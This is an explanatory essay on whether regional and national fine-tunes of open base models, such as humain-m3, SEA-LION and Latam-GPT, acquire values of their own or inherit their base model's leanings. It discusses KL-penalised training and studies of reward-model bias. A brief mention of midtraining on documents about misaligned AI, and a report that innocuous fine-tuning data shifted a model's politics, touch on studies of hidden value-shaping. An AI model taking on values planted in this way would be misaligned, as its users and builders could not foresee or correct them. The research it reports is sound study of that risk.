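# Community versions of one AI model: independent values or cultural surface?

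## How one base model becomes many community versions

Many of the AI language models that governments, regions and language groups present as their own began as someone else's. A company such as Meta in the United States or Alibaba in China trains a large general-purpose model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Another organisation downloads this base model and trains it further on local text, local instructions or both to make a community version. The community may be a nation, a region, a faith or the speakers of one language.

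One large example is humain-m3, an Arabic model announced in September 2026 by HUMAIN (2026), a company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up the year before. The model starts from MiniMax-M3, the flagship of the Chinese firm MiniMax. HUMAIN commissioned it and MiniMax delivered it, according to the announcement printed by the news site GDN Online. It has 428 billion weights and was trained further on more than one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of what HUMAIN calls "Arabic-native content". It averaged 89.37 percent on seven public Arabic tests, the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). That is 9.03 points above MiniMax-M3 and about two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

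The nine-point gain on Arabic tests is good evidence that the extra training improved the model's Arabic, but it doesn't show how humain-m3 handles a question that sets two values against each other, such as a daughter's wish to study abroad against her parents' refusal. Its answer might reflect HUMAIN's choices, or it might be what MiniMax-M3 would have said anyway, in better Arabic. So it is unclear whether this kind of adaptation gives a community a model with values of its own or adds local language and manners to a model whose leanings stay the same. If MiniMax-M3 gets a drug interaction wrong, humain-m3 may get it wrong too, and two community versions could disagree about family duty while both making that error.

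### How developers make a language model

The work has three main stages, and values can enter at each of them.

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect trillions of tokens from websites, books, scientific papers and program code, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, the penalty for that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the average penalty. Grammar, facts, styles of argument and common opinions all help predict the next token, so the model learns all of them, roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

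Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model, which continues text, into one that converses. Developers gather thousands to millions of example prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model is penalized for prediction errors as in pretraining, but usually only on the tokens of the answer. It learns a format and a tone from these examples, as well as positions on which requests to refuse, when to send someone to a doctor, and whether to take a side on abortion or lay out several views.

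Preference optimization comes next. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They fit the scores so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to maximise

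average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how much that movement costs. The second term is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, and a language model that wanders too far will find nonsense that scores well. For a community version the term has a further consequence, since the starting model may be one that another organisation built. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and works from the pairs themselves, but it too measures change against a starting checkpoint. Some developers also have a model judge the answers against a constitution, a written list of principles.

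Most recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks where a computer can check the result. The full process produces a chat checkpoint, a model that converses, refuses some things and takes stances on others. Developers often release this checkpoint as "a model".

### Ways of adapting one

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to write a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The model's weights stay the same. An Islamic bank in Malaysia could write one telling a chat model to answer in Malay and follow the Shafi'i school of law. This takes only a page or two of text and access to a running model, but it also gives the least control. How well the instructions work depends on the model's existing training, and if the model runs on a foreign company's servers, that company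 or its government can change or withdraw it. For example, 华尔街见闻 reports that Fable 5 came out in June 2026, went offline within days under a US export-control directive, and returned worldwide only in July.

A builder can go a step further by training a small add-on to the model's weights, usually with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model consists mostly of large matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the adapted model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. A few hundred to tens of thousands of example answers can be enough for training, and one server can be enough for a mid-sized model. The builder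 needs either the weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. Because the add-on is a small separate file, an operator can keep a single copy of the base model in memory and switch between add-ons for different communities.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. During training, the computer has to store each weight with its gradient and some running averages, which takes around 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory to train, compared with about 140 gigabytes to run. Training at this scale requires several servers and people who know how to operate them. It also requires tens of thousands or more example answers, plus comparisons between answers if preference optimization follows. Someone in the community has to write or at least check this data, and this step draws on the community's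 own judgment more directly than any other.

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in how many weights they train. Builders choose the training data separately, and can use either method with example answers, preference pairs or raw text.

In continued pretraining, the builder trains the model further on next-token prediction, using raw text such as local newspapers, books, court decisions and forum posts. The amount ranges from a few billion tokens to the trillion used for humain-m3. Builders normally mix in some English and code, because a model trained on only one kind of text tends to lose skills it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Afterwards, they usually need another round of supervised fine-tuning. The method requires a computing cluster and a large body of text in the target language. Arabic can supply a trillion tokens, but most of the world's languages cannot come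 near that. The builder now controls a substantial part of the model's training data, but the original part is still larger. MiniMax's release post for M3 describes scaling training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens. If M3 was trained on that much, HUMAIN's trillion Arabic tokens make up about one percent of the total.

Builders control the first stage, pretraining, only if they train a model from scratch. That takes a lot of computing for a large model such as South Korea's A.X K1, built by a consortium under SK Telecom. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an interactive index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the model has 519 billion weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at first and 1,536 by the end, or roughly two million chip-hours. Smaller models need far less computing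 but still need a lot of text, which pushes builders back towards English. Saudi Arabia's earlier ALLaM family includes an Arabic model with 7 billion weights that its developers trained from scratch. According to HUMAIN's model card, *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, it trained on 4 trillion tokens of English, then 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English, so more than three quarters of its training text was in English.

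### What national projects do

The best count of such efforts is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state sponsors or presents as under national control. According to its methodology note, the index includes only government-backed projects and excludes the United States and China. It therefore leaves out church models, company models and volunteer projects that have no government backing.

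In January 2026 the index held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language-model efforts. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, broke down the 50 in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay for the newsletter Consensus Drift. Forty had disclosed how they built their models. Of these, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and 4 did both. A project can do both, as ALLaM did. Chavez lists it among the models built on Llama, but its developers trained the 7-billion-weight preview from scratch.

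The 23 projects that used a base model named 36 in total, because several used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for 3.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an August update, raised the total to 184 projects in 67 countries. In the June data behind it, CNAS tracked about 63 model projects, of which 25 named a base and 21 trained from scratch. (The update puts the from-scratch share at about 40 percent, not a third, presumably because it uses a narrower total.) The remaining projects, at least 17 and more than a quarter of the 63, have published neither a base nor a claim to have trained from scratch, so outsiders cannot tell what those models inherited or from whom.

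Llama was still the most common base in June, with 14 of the 25, but projects are shifting toward Chinese models. Only one sovereign project used Qwen before 2025. By mid-2026, CNAS had found Chinese models in the projects of six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Kazakhstan. The United Arab Emirates built K2-Think, its flagship reasoning model, on Qwen 2.5. humain-m3, which came too late for the June data, is part of this shift. The number of models trained from scratch is also growing, though about two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights.

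Three regional projects come up repeatedly in the research on community versions.

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a national research programme. The programme trained the first versions, small models from 2023, from scratch. Later versions have the same purpose but adapt Llama, Gemma and, most recently, Qwen.

Sahabat-AI is an Indonesian community version built on another community version, SEA-LION. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched it in 2024. They took SEA-LION models that AI Singapore had adapted from Llama and Gemma and trained them further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. Consensus Drift groups Sahabat-AI under Llama.

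Latam-GPT is the Latin American counterpart, also built on Llama. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project together with institutions across the region. They aim to build a model that handles Latin American history, law and usage better than commercial models.

How much a community project inherits from the original model depends on which checkpoint it starts from, and many start from a chat checkpoint. AI Singapore, for example, built its third-generation Llama models on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than the pretrained-only model. A chat checkpoint already follows instructions, which saves a small team months of work, and for some models it is the only version available. But the community then inherits the maker's later training as well as what the model learned from pretraining text. That includes the refusals, tone and positions on disputed questions that the maker's staff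 and contractors chose for the maker's own reasons.

The starting point for humain-m3 is not public. The announcement mentions only the "MiniMax-M3 lineage". The M3 weights that MiniMax published are a chat checkpoint with switchable reasoning modes, but MiniMax itself delivered the Saudi model and could have started from an earlier internal checkpoint. The model was also unfinished in September, when HUMAIN offered a research preview and planned to release the weights the following month, after "safety training and alignment". That step determines much of what a user would recognise as the model's values, and the announcement does not specify who would carry it out or whose standards would apply.

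### Two positions

Builders of community versions tend to believe the result is truly theirs. Speaking about an earlier Saudi chat service that runs on ALLaM, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said such technologies can be ["rooted in our own language, infrastructure, and values"](HUMAIN).

HUMAIN had more than 600 experts help refine the ALLaM model behind that service. The case for this view starts with reasoning, coding and tool use, which work much the same way in Riyadh as in Shanghai, so a country loses nothing by importing them. The country has to supply knowledge of its own society and a sense of how to answer. Those come from the later stages of training, which it can afford. Pretraining exposes a model to the arguments of believers and atheists, liberals and conservatives, and later training selects among them. A borrowed base need not determine what people make from it. Turkey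 adopted the Swiss civil code almost whole in 1926, and Turkish judges have used it to make Turkish law ever since.

Having the weights strengthens the case. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, that the Saudi side gets a foundation it can control, upgrade and deeply localise. If the model answers badly on inheritance or how to conduct a funeral, its owners can keep correcting it without asking anyone's permission. On this view, if dozens of countries can do the same, the world gets many separately controlled models, which no single company would provide, and one developer's bias or mistake does not spread to everyone.

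Sceptics point out that a community adds little to the base model's training, perhaps a hundredth of the text, often less, and some thousands of example answers. These data cover only the questions the builders thought of, so the model's answers to other questions still depend on its earlier training. Preference optimization, in its usual form, also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Language, greetings, proverbs and a local name are the easiest things to change and the first that people notice, so a version can look thoroughly local to its sponsors while handling hard cases just as the base model would. The tests that builders publish do little to reveal this, because they mostly measure language and knowledge.

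Sceptics also argue that a community has reason to write training examples only against faults it knows about, so an undiscovered fault in Llama could persist in 14 national projects at once.

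## What would make a community version's values its own

People call a model "culturally aligned" for at least four different reasons. Suppose a Saudi woman wins a scholarship in Toronto and her parents refuse to let her go. A model might discuss her case in fluent Arabic. It might correctly describe the customs, such as which uncle the family will consult and how she should address her father. It might accurately report what share of Saudis think a daughter should obey. Or it might advise her roughly as thoughtful people in her community would, even though its training examples included no case like hers. Judgement in unfamiliar conflicts like this is what people usually mean by a model's values, and a model can have the other three abilities without it.

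Fluency is the easiest quality to test, but it is a poor guide to the rest. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) cites an Arabic model that once linked prayer with drinking alcohol, a mistake no grammar test would catch. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a study that compared models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey, which polls people in about 120 countries. The study found no consistent link between a model's skill in several languages and how closely it matches the values of the people who speak them.

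Questions about customs have right answers. A tourist with a good guidebook could answer these two, which come from different tests that Agarwal and colleagues use. One is about which Hindu god people worship as a monkey. In the other, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's house in India, and the model has to judge whether that was acceptable.

Opinions predict judgement badly, although they look much closer to values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, then ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. Given two values, a person's questionnaire answers predicted which one they would rank higher in a situation about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.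 Some of this weakness may come from the method, because a language model mapped the values people named to the questionnaire's ten categories. But priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but far less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

The same opinion can rest on different values. Two of Yao and colleagues' participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore cared about accuracy and the one from China cared about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that set off a panic. A model that had learned only their shared opinion would have no basis for predicting either person's view of that report.

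For this reason, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests models on value conflicts, which are situations with two possible actions, each recommended by a different value. A model's value profile is the pattern of its stances and trade-offs across many such conflicts.

### Values, practices and ownership

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made a similar distinction within human cultures. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he pictures a culture as an onion. The outer skins are symbols (words, dress, flags), heroes and rituals, such as ways of greeting. He calls these practices, and outsiders can see them. The core is values, which he describes as strong feelings about what is good or evil, decent or indecent. Children absorb most of their values before age ten, largely without noticing. Researchers have to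 infer values from how people act and from questionnaire answers that "should not always be taken literally".

Hofstede found that nations differ mostly in their values, while companies differ mostly in their practices, which employees learn on the job. A multinational can therefore teach the same routines to staff in forty countries without changing their values. Sceptics think a community version similarly learns local practices late, on top of a core that formed elsewhere. The comparison is useful but proves nothing about language models, because a model has no childhood and later training can change the same weights that pretraining set.

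Hofstede's division also doesn't settle whose values they are. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took up a related problem in 1971. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and takes it, but wishes the desire did not move him, and can truthfully say that the force behind the act is not his own. T. M. Scanlon, writing about 25 years of Frankfurt's essays, finds that Frankfurt asks throughout them when a desire can be said to "belong to" a person.

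Frankfurt's account can be useful even if a language model has no desires, because the community can supply the second-order desires. Its members can endorse how their model decides or wish it decided differently. If the model keeps telling daughters to follow their own wishes, and the community objects but cannot train the habit away, the community is in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Frankfurt adds that people whose will matches what they want it to be can still lack freedom if the match is "only a happy chance". Endorsement is therefore not enough to make a model's values the community's own. The model must also decide as it does because of what the community put in, and checking this means considering how the model would have decided if that contribution had been different.

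### Changing the base and keeping the community

A community version of a model has independent values if they depend mainly on what the community contributes and would change little with a different base model. Contributions include all the local text, example answers and preference pairs the community supplies, and perhaps a constitution. A version's values can be recorded as one number per question, such as the share of repeated runs in which it supports a policy. This definition does not cover factual errors.

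Measuring this requires at least two base models and two communities, with a version for each of the four combinations. The numbers below are invented and show each version's support for a single policy.

| Invented example 1 | Base X | Base Y |
|---|---|---|
| Community A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Community B | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Changing the base while keeping the community moves support by 0.30, five times as much as the 0.06 from changing the community while keeping the base. The choice of base accounts for 96 percent of the variance among the four numbers. Community A's version on base Y is much closer to community B's version on the same base than to A's own version on base X, so the diversity between the communities is on the surface. Someone who saw only the versions on base X might miss this, because those two disagree a little in the expected direction and could be taken to have independent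 outlooks.

| Invented example 2 | Base X | Base Y |
|---|---|---|
| Community A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Community B | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Here the community effect is 0.32 and the base effect 0.05. Either community could switch suppliers and keep nearly the same model.

With real data, the average should use the absolute values of the differences, because signed differences can cancel out. Suppose A's version rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when the base changes, and B's falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The average base effect would then be zero, although neither community keeps its position. A real profile also covers hundreds of questions, and a community's input may determine the answers about family while the base determines those about free speech. Independence is therefore a matter of degree and can differ by topic.

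A small base effect can also mislead if the two bases resemble each other. If X and Y both lean towards individual choice, swapping them changes little, even if the community hasn't decided anything. Liu and colleagues found some resemblance between four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families. They measured which values lay close together inside each model, and the patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same ordering. That result concerns how values relate to one another, not how strongly each model favours them, but it is still a reason to run the test on bases that differ as much as possible.

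For humain-m3, a full grid would mean repeating a trillion tokens of training on a second base, then doing the same for another community. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) reports experiments with a similar design that take less compute. In a simulated social network, each agent had a persona made of a short biography and up to five old posts, and the researchers rotated the base models so that different models played the same persona. In runs with four base models, the base explained 31.7 percent of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts drew, and the persona explained 5.6 percent. With two base models, the shares were 10.2 and 8.6 percent, so the results depend on which models are included. The personas were also only text in a prompt, the lightest kind of adaptation, and these figures measure comments rather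 than values.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to values by holding the later training fixed and changing what it started from. They took two copies of a small pretrained-only Llama model and trained each on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, citing affordability for one copy and loyalty to American culture for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. In the notation above, the two copies had the same c but different V.

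This shows that identical community data can teach different values to models with different starting points. It doesn't show how large the effect is for ordinary base models, since Li and colleagues prepared theirs for the purpose. The effect may also fade with more training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from similar training, in which the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

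### Hard cases

Some communities already agree with the base model. Suppose that 60 percent of a community supports a policy, and that base Y supports it in 60 percent of runs before any local training. The community's version will match its public without differing from the base. Whether the match is the community's own depends on what the same training process would have done with other input. If examples from a community with 20 percent support would have pulled the model down to about 22 percent, the process follows its input and the match is the community's own. If they would have left it at 58 percent, the match is what Frankfurt calls a happy chance. The community is then like Frankfurt's willing addict, who would take the drug whatever he wanted but is delighted to be an addict. In Frankfurt's view, such a person acts of his own free will, although his will is not free. A community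 in this position can reasonably stand behind what its model does, but it doesn't control it, and may find that out when the base model's maker releases a new version with different leanings.

A version can also differ from its base at random. Fine-tuning on a small, messy dataset may shift hundreds of answers for no reason the community would recognise. Such a model looks very independent when measured by distance from the base. Builders can check for this by repeating the training with the same data and a different random seed. If the repeats differ from one another as much as versions for different communities do, the apparent community effect is noise. Noise of this size is plausible because surveys of models are unreliable even without retraining. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that random seeds and rewording moved the answer more than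 models differed from each other in 42 percent of the model and question pairs that could be scored.

A repeatable change in a model's answers may not bring them closer to the community's values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that naming a country in the prompt generally moved answers more than translating the question did, but not always towards that country's survey responses. A large community effect is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a community to own its model's values, because the model's profile also has to move towards the values the community holds.

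But people in a community rarely all agree. Imagine a country where 80 percent of people think the daughter should defer to her parents and 20 percent, mostly from one religious minority, think she should decide. A version that always sides with the parents could easily pass the test, with a large community effect and almost no base effect, while ignoring the view of a fifth of the country. Matching the proportions wouldn't obviously fix this, because a model that sided with the daughter in a random fifth of conversations would serve nobody. A version might do better to explain both positions or ask which tradition the family follows.

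Differences within a country can be nearly as large as those between countries. On a values questionnaire, Yao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, compared with 0.354 between cultures. How much nationality matters depends on the questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examined which Europeans' answers the models matched. On a set of broad, value-laden questions, country explained at least as much as fifteen social and demographic factors combined. On a questionnaire about personal values, it explained much less than those factors for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral models, though not for Claude Opus 4.6.

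So c always comes from particular people, and a version can be independent of Meta but depend entirely on a ministry. Researchers can run the same test inside a country by treating the minority as a separate community and checking whether its input changes the profile at all. What contributors report also matters. Yao and colleagues asked participants to answer once for themselves and once for what their community expects, and the two sets of answers differed. When language models simulated these communities, the results were almost always closer to the expectations than to the personal views. A model built from such simulations could be more conventional than the people it represents.

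The last case is a community whose values came partly from outside. Many young people in Jakarta and São Paulo grew up with the same films and social media that the base models were pretrained on. If they and the model agree, both may have learned from the same sources. Philosophers argue about a similar problem with individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a standard objection to Frankfurt, that manipulation or oppression can shape people's second-order judgements about their desires just as much as the desires themselves. Checking those judgements with third-order ones raises the same problem again. Some philosophers therefore consider whether a person's values developed in a way that left room for reflection. Others require that people form their desires free of outside constraint. But the entry also notes that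 a plausible account has to count most adults as autonomous. Similarly, a rule against foreign influence would leave hardly any community with values of its own.

It seems better to take the community's values as they are and ask only whether the model follows them. But the origin of c matters when builders short of local examples have a large foreign model write or grade them. Examples written by base X carry some of X's leanings, which remain when the builders use the same data on base Y. The measured community effect will then include X's influence and overstate the community's own.

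### Learning the value or the manner

A model may learn the wrong thing from examples even when the community writes all of them. Suppose every answer in which the elders' view prevails also uses honorifics and a proverb. A model could learn either to give weight to the elders or to favour whichever option comes with honorifics and a proverb, because both fit the training data.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test around this ambiguity by pairing eleven values, including justice, tradition and not doing harm, with superficial features such as formal or informal language. Following Frankfurt, they distinguish values such as justice, which people want to want, from preferences such as a formal tone, which people simply want. In each trial, the model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who might always choose avoiding harm in formal language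 over justice in informal language. The model then has to predict what the same user would choose when the pairings are swapped, so that avoiding harm comes in informal language and justice in formal language.

Nine models followed the value in 30 percent of cases on average, and the superficial feature in the rest. All nine scored below the 50 percent that guessing would give. Giving them more examples made no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33 percent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. The models did best on tradition, at 51 percent, which is still no better than guessing.

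The test is deliberately severe because value and feature coincide perfectly in its examples, while real data are messier. Ashkinaze and colleagues also concede that the value isn't always the reasonable guess. They checked the materials on people, who predicted the expected choice 91 percent of the time, but these people were told which value the user preferred, so the result doesn't show how well a person would do at the models' task. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old.

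The main limit for community versions is that the models learned from examples in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning, and the two can have quite different effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics with a right-wing or left-wing slant. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same political direction, although the data never mentioned those topics. Putting five of the examples in a prompt shifted the answers in the same direction, but much less.

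Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 conversations about musical taste that leaned towards country music and mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, the model's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on something close to a superficial preference changed the model's politics. The 30 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a model would change if it were fine-tuned on ten thousand local answers. It might pick up more of a community's values than the benchmark suggests, or values that nobody meant to teach.

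## What a community version inherits from its base model

Inheritance is easiest to calculate in preference optimization, because the training objective includes the starting model. The objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it has an exact solution.

### The base model in the formula

At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires the reward, minus the penalty weight times the logarithm of (new probability ÷ base probability), to be equal for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

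new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The notation comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Their β is the inverse of the β in the objective given earlier, so here a large β means a weak penalty.

The reward therefore multiplies the base model's probability rather than replacing it. In the example of the daughter with the scholarship, let option B be advice to defer to her parents. Suppose 70 percent of a community's raters prefer B and the reward model captures this perfectly. The gap between the two options' scores is then ln(7/3), about 0.85, and with β = 1 the training multiplies the odds of B by 7/3. A base model that was evenly split moves to 70 percent for B, matching the raters. If the base model gave B only 10 percent of the time,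 the odds go from 1:9 to 7:27, or about 21 percent.

| Base model's share for B | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the versions built on the 10 percent and 50 percent bases start 40 points apart and end 49 points apart, despite identical training on the same preferences. For a second community, where only 30 percent of raters prefer B, the version built on the 50 percent base would end at 30 percent and the version built on the 10 percent base at about 5 percent. In this example, changing the base moves the answer by 37 points on average, compared with 28 for changing the community.

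With a weaker penalty, as in the last column, the base model has almost no effect. But all three versions then recommend B nearly every time, which removes the view of the 30 percent who preferred A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this extreme preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the penalty passes on the base model's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so collecting better ratings doesn't solve the problem. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety in the answers and doesn't use the base model. In their tests, it reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29 percent for a Llama 2 model and 41 percent for a smaller one.

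The formula describes training that reaches the optimum, but real training often stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty changed little compared with stopping early. Stopping early also leaves a model near its base, though without the exact proportions in the table. Direct preference optimization depends on the starting model too. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), its implied reward is badly calibrated for answers the starting model hardly ever gives and undefined for those it never gives.

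Even without the penalty, a model isn't fully free of its base. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own answers, with supervised fine-tuning. Many different models can do a new task well, and reinforcement learning tended to find those closest to the original. This is partly because training can only reinforce an answer that the model produces at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning can move a model arbitrarily far from the original, because people supply the answers. A community that writes its own examples is therefore less bound by the formula than one that only ranks what the model already writes.

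### Topics the community leaves out

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the prior, the probabilities before any new evidence, and the reward supplies the evidence. If the evidence favours no answer over another, the updated probabilities equal the prior.

This explains why a community version falls back on its base model where the community has given no guidance. Suppose a builder collects thousands of comparisons about marriage, prayer and inheritance but none about organ donation. If the reward is the same for every answer about organ donation, the exponential factor cancels out and the community version keeps the base model's probabilities. So if the base model recommended donation in 80 percent of runs, the community version does too, though it may add a fitting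 religious greeting.

Training changes weights that the model uses for every topic, so a shift in one area can spread to others. Graham and colleagues found that training a model on slanted economics answers changed its views on criminal justice. The community's training can also shift the model's views on organ donation, but in a direction the community didn't choose. A reward model, meanwhile, scores any text, including text on subjects its training data never covered. It will score some answers about organ donation higher than others based on what it learned before anyone in the community trained it, since a reward model is usually an adapted language model.

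### Reward models with leanings of their own

Christian and colleagues examined this second route of inheritance. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

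For the new study, Christian and colleagues took ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used the models to score words from psychologists' lists for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as freedom, success and ability, and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as love, family and friendship.

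The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect approval and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The two groups differed only in emphasis, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten best-scoring tokens (on average, 3.67 versus 2.33 for Llama and 5 versus 0 for Gemma). A second word list, covering five moral concerns, also showed differences between the bases. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are harder to interpret because the order did not reverse on the negative questions.

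To find the source, the researchers measured the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma chat checkpoint gave to the same words, and found the same split. The pretrained-only versions also had it, which rules out the makers' chat training as the sole cause.

The formula can also be used in reverse, with the logarithm of the ratio between any two models' probabilities serving as the reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues calculated this reward for turning Gemma into Llama, weighting it so that tokens neither model would plausibly write didn't count. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with size. This is some reason to doubt that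 such differences will disappear as models get larger, although both families date from 2024.

#### The controlled training runs

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from chat checkpoints of Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) and used the same data, settings and LoRA method for both. One dataset held about 77,000 preference pairs, and they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

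In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two base models, Llama and Gemma, was widest at the start. It narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stabilised without closing. Across the other runs, the amount of data mattered but its source made little difference, and it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. Few communities have that many, since a hundred people would each have to make a thousand comparisons.

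Even this amount didn't work for every base model. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma version did. The gap between the Qwen and Llama versions did not shrink during training, may have grown, and was still present at 106,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that group's method was designed to preserve the base model's language ability and may have preserved its leanings too, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training on 630,000 pairs would fail.

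Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers limit the questions they can ask. Earlier work on slightly longer answers gave similar patterns, but they call those results preliminary. Their own training runs used only models with 2 and 3 billion weights. A ranking of words also falls well short of a value profile. A reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still score advice to the daughter the same way as one that ranks them in the opposite order.

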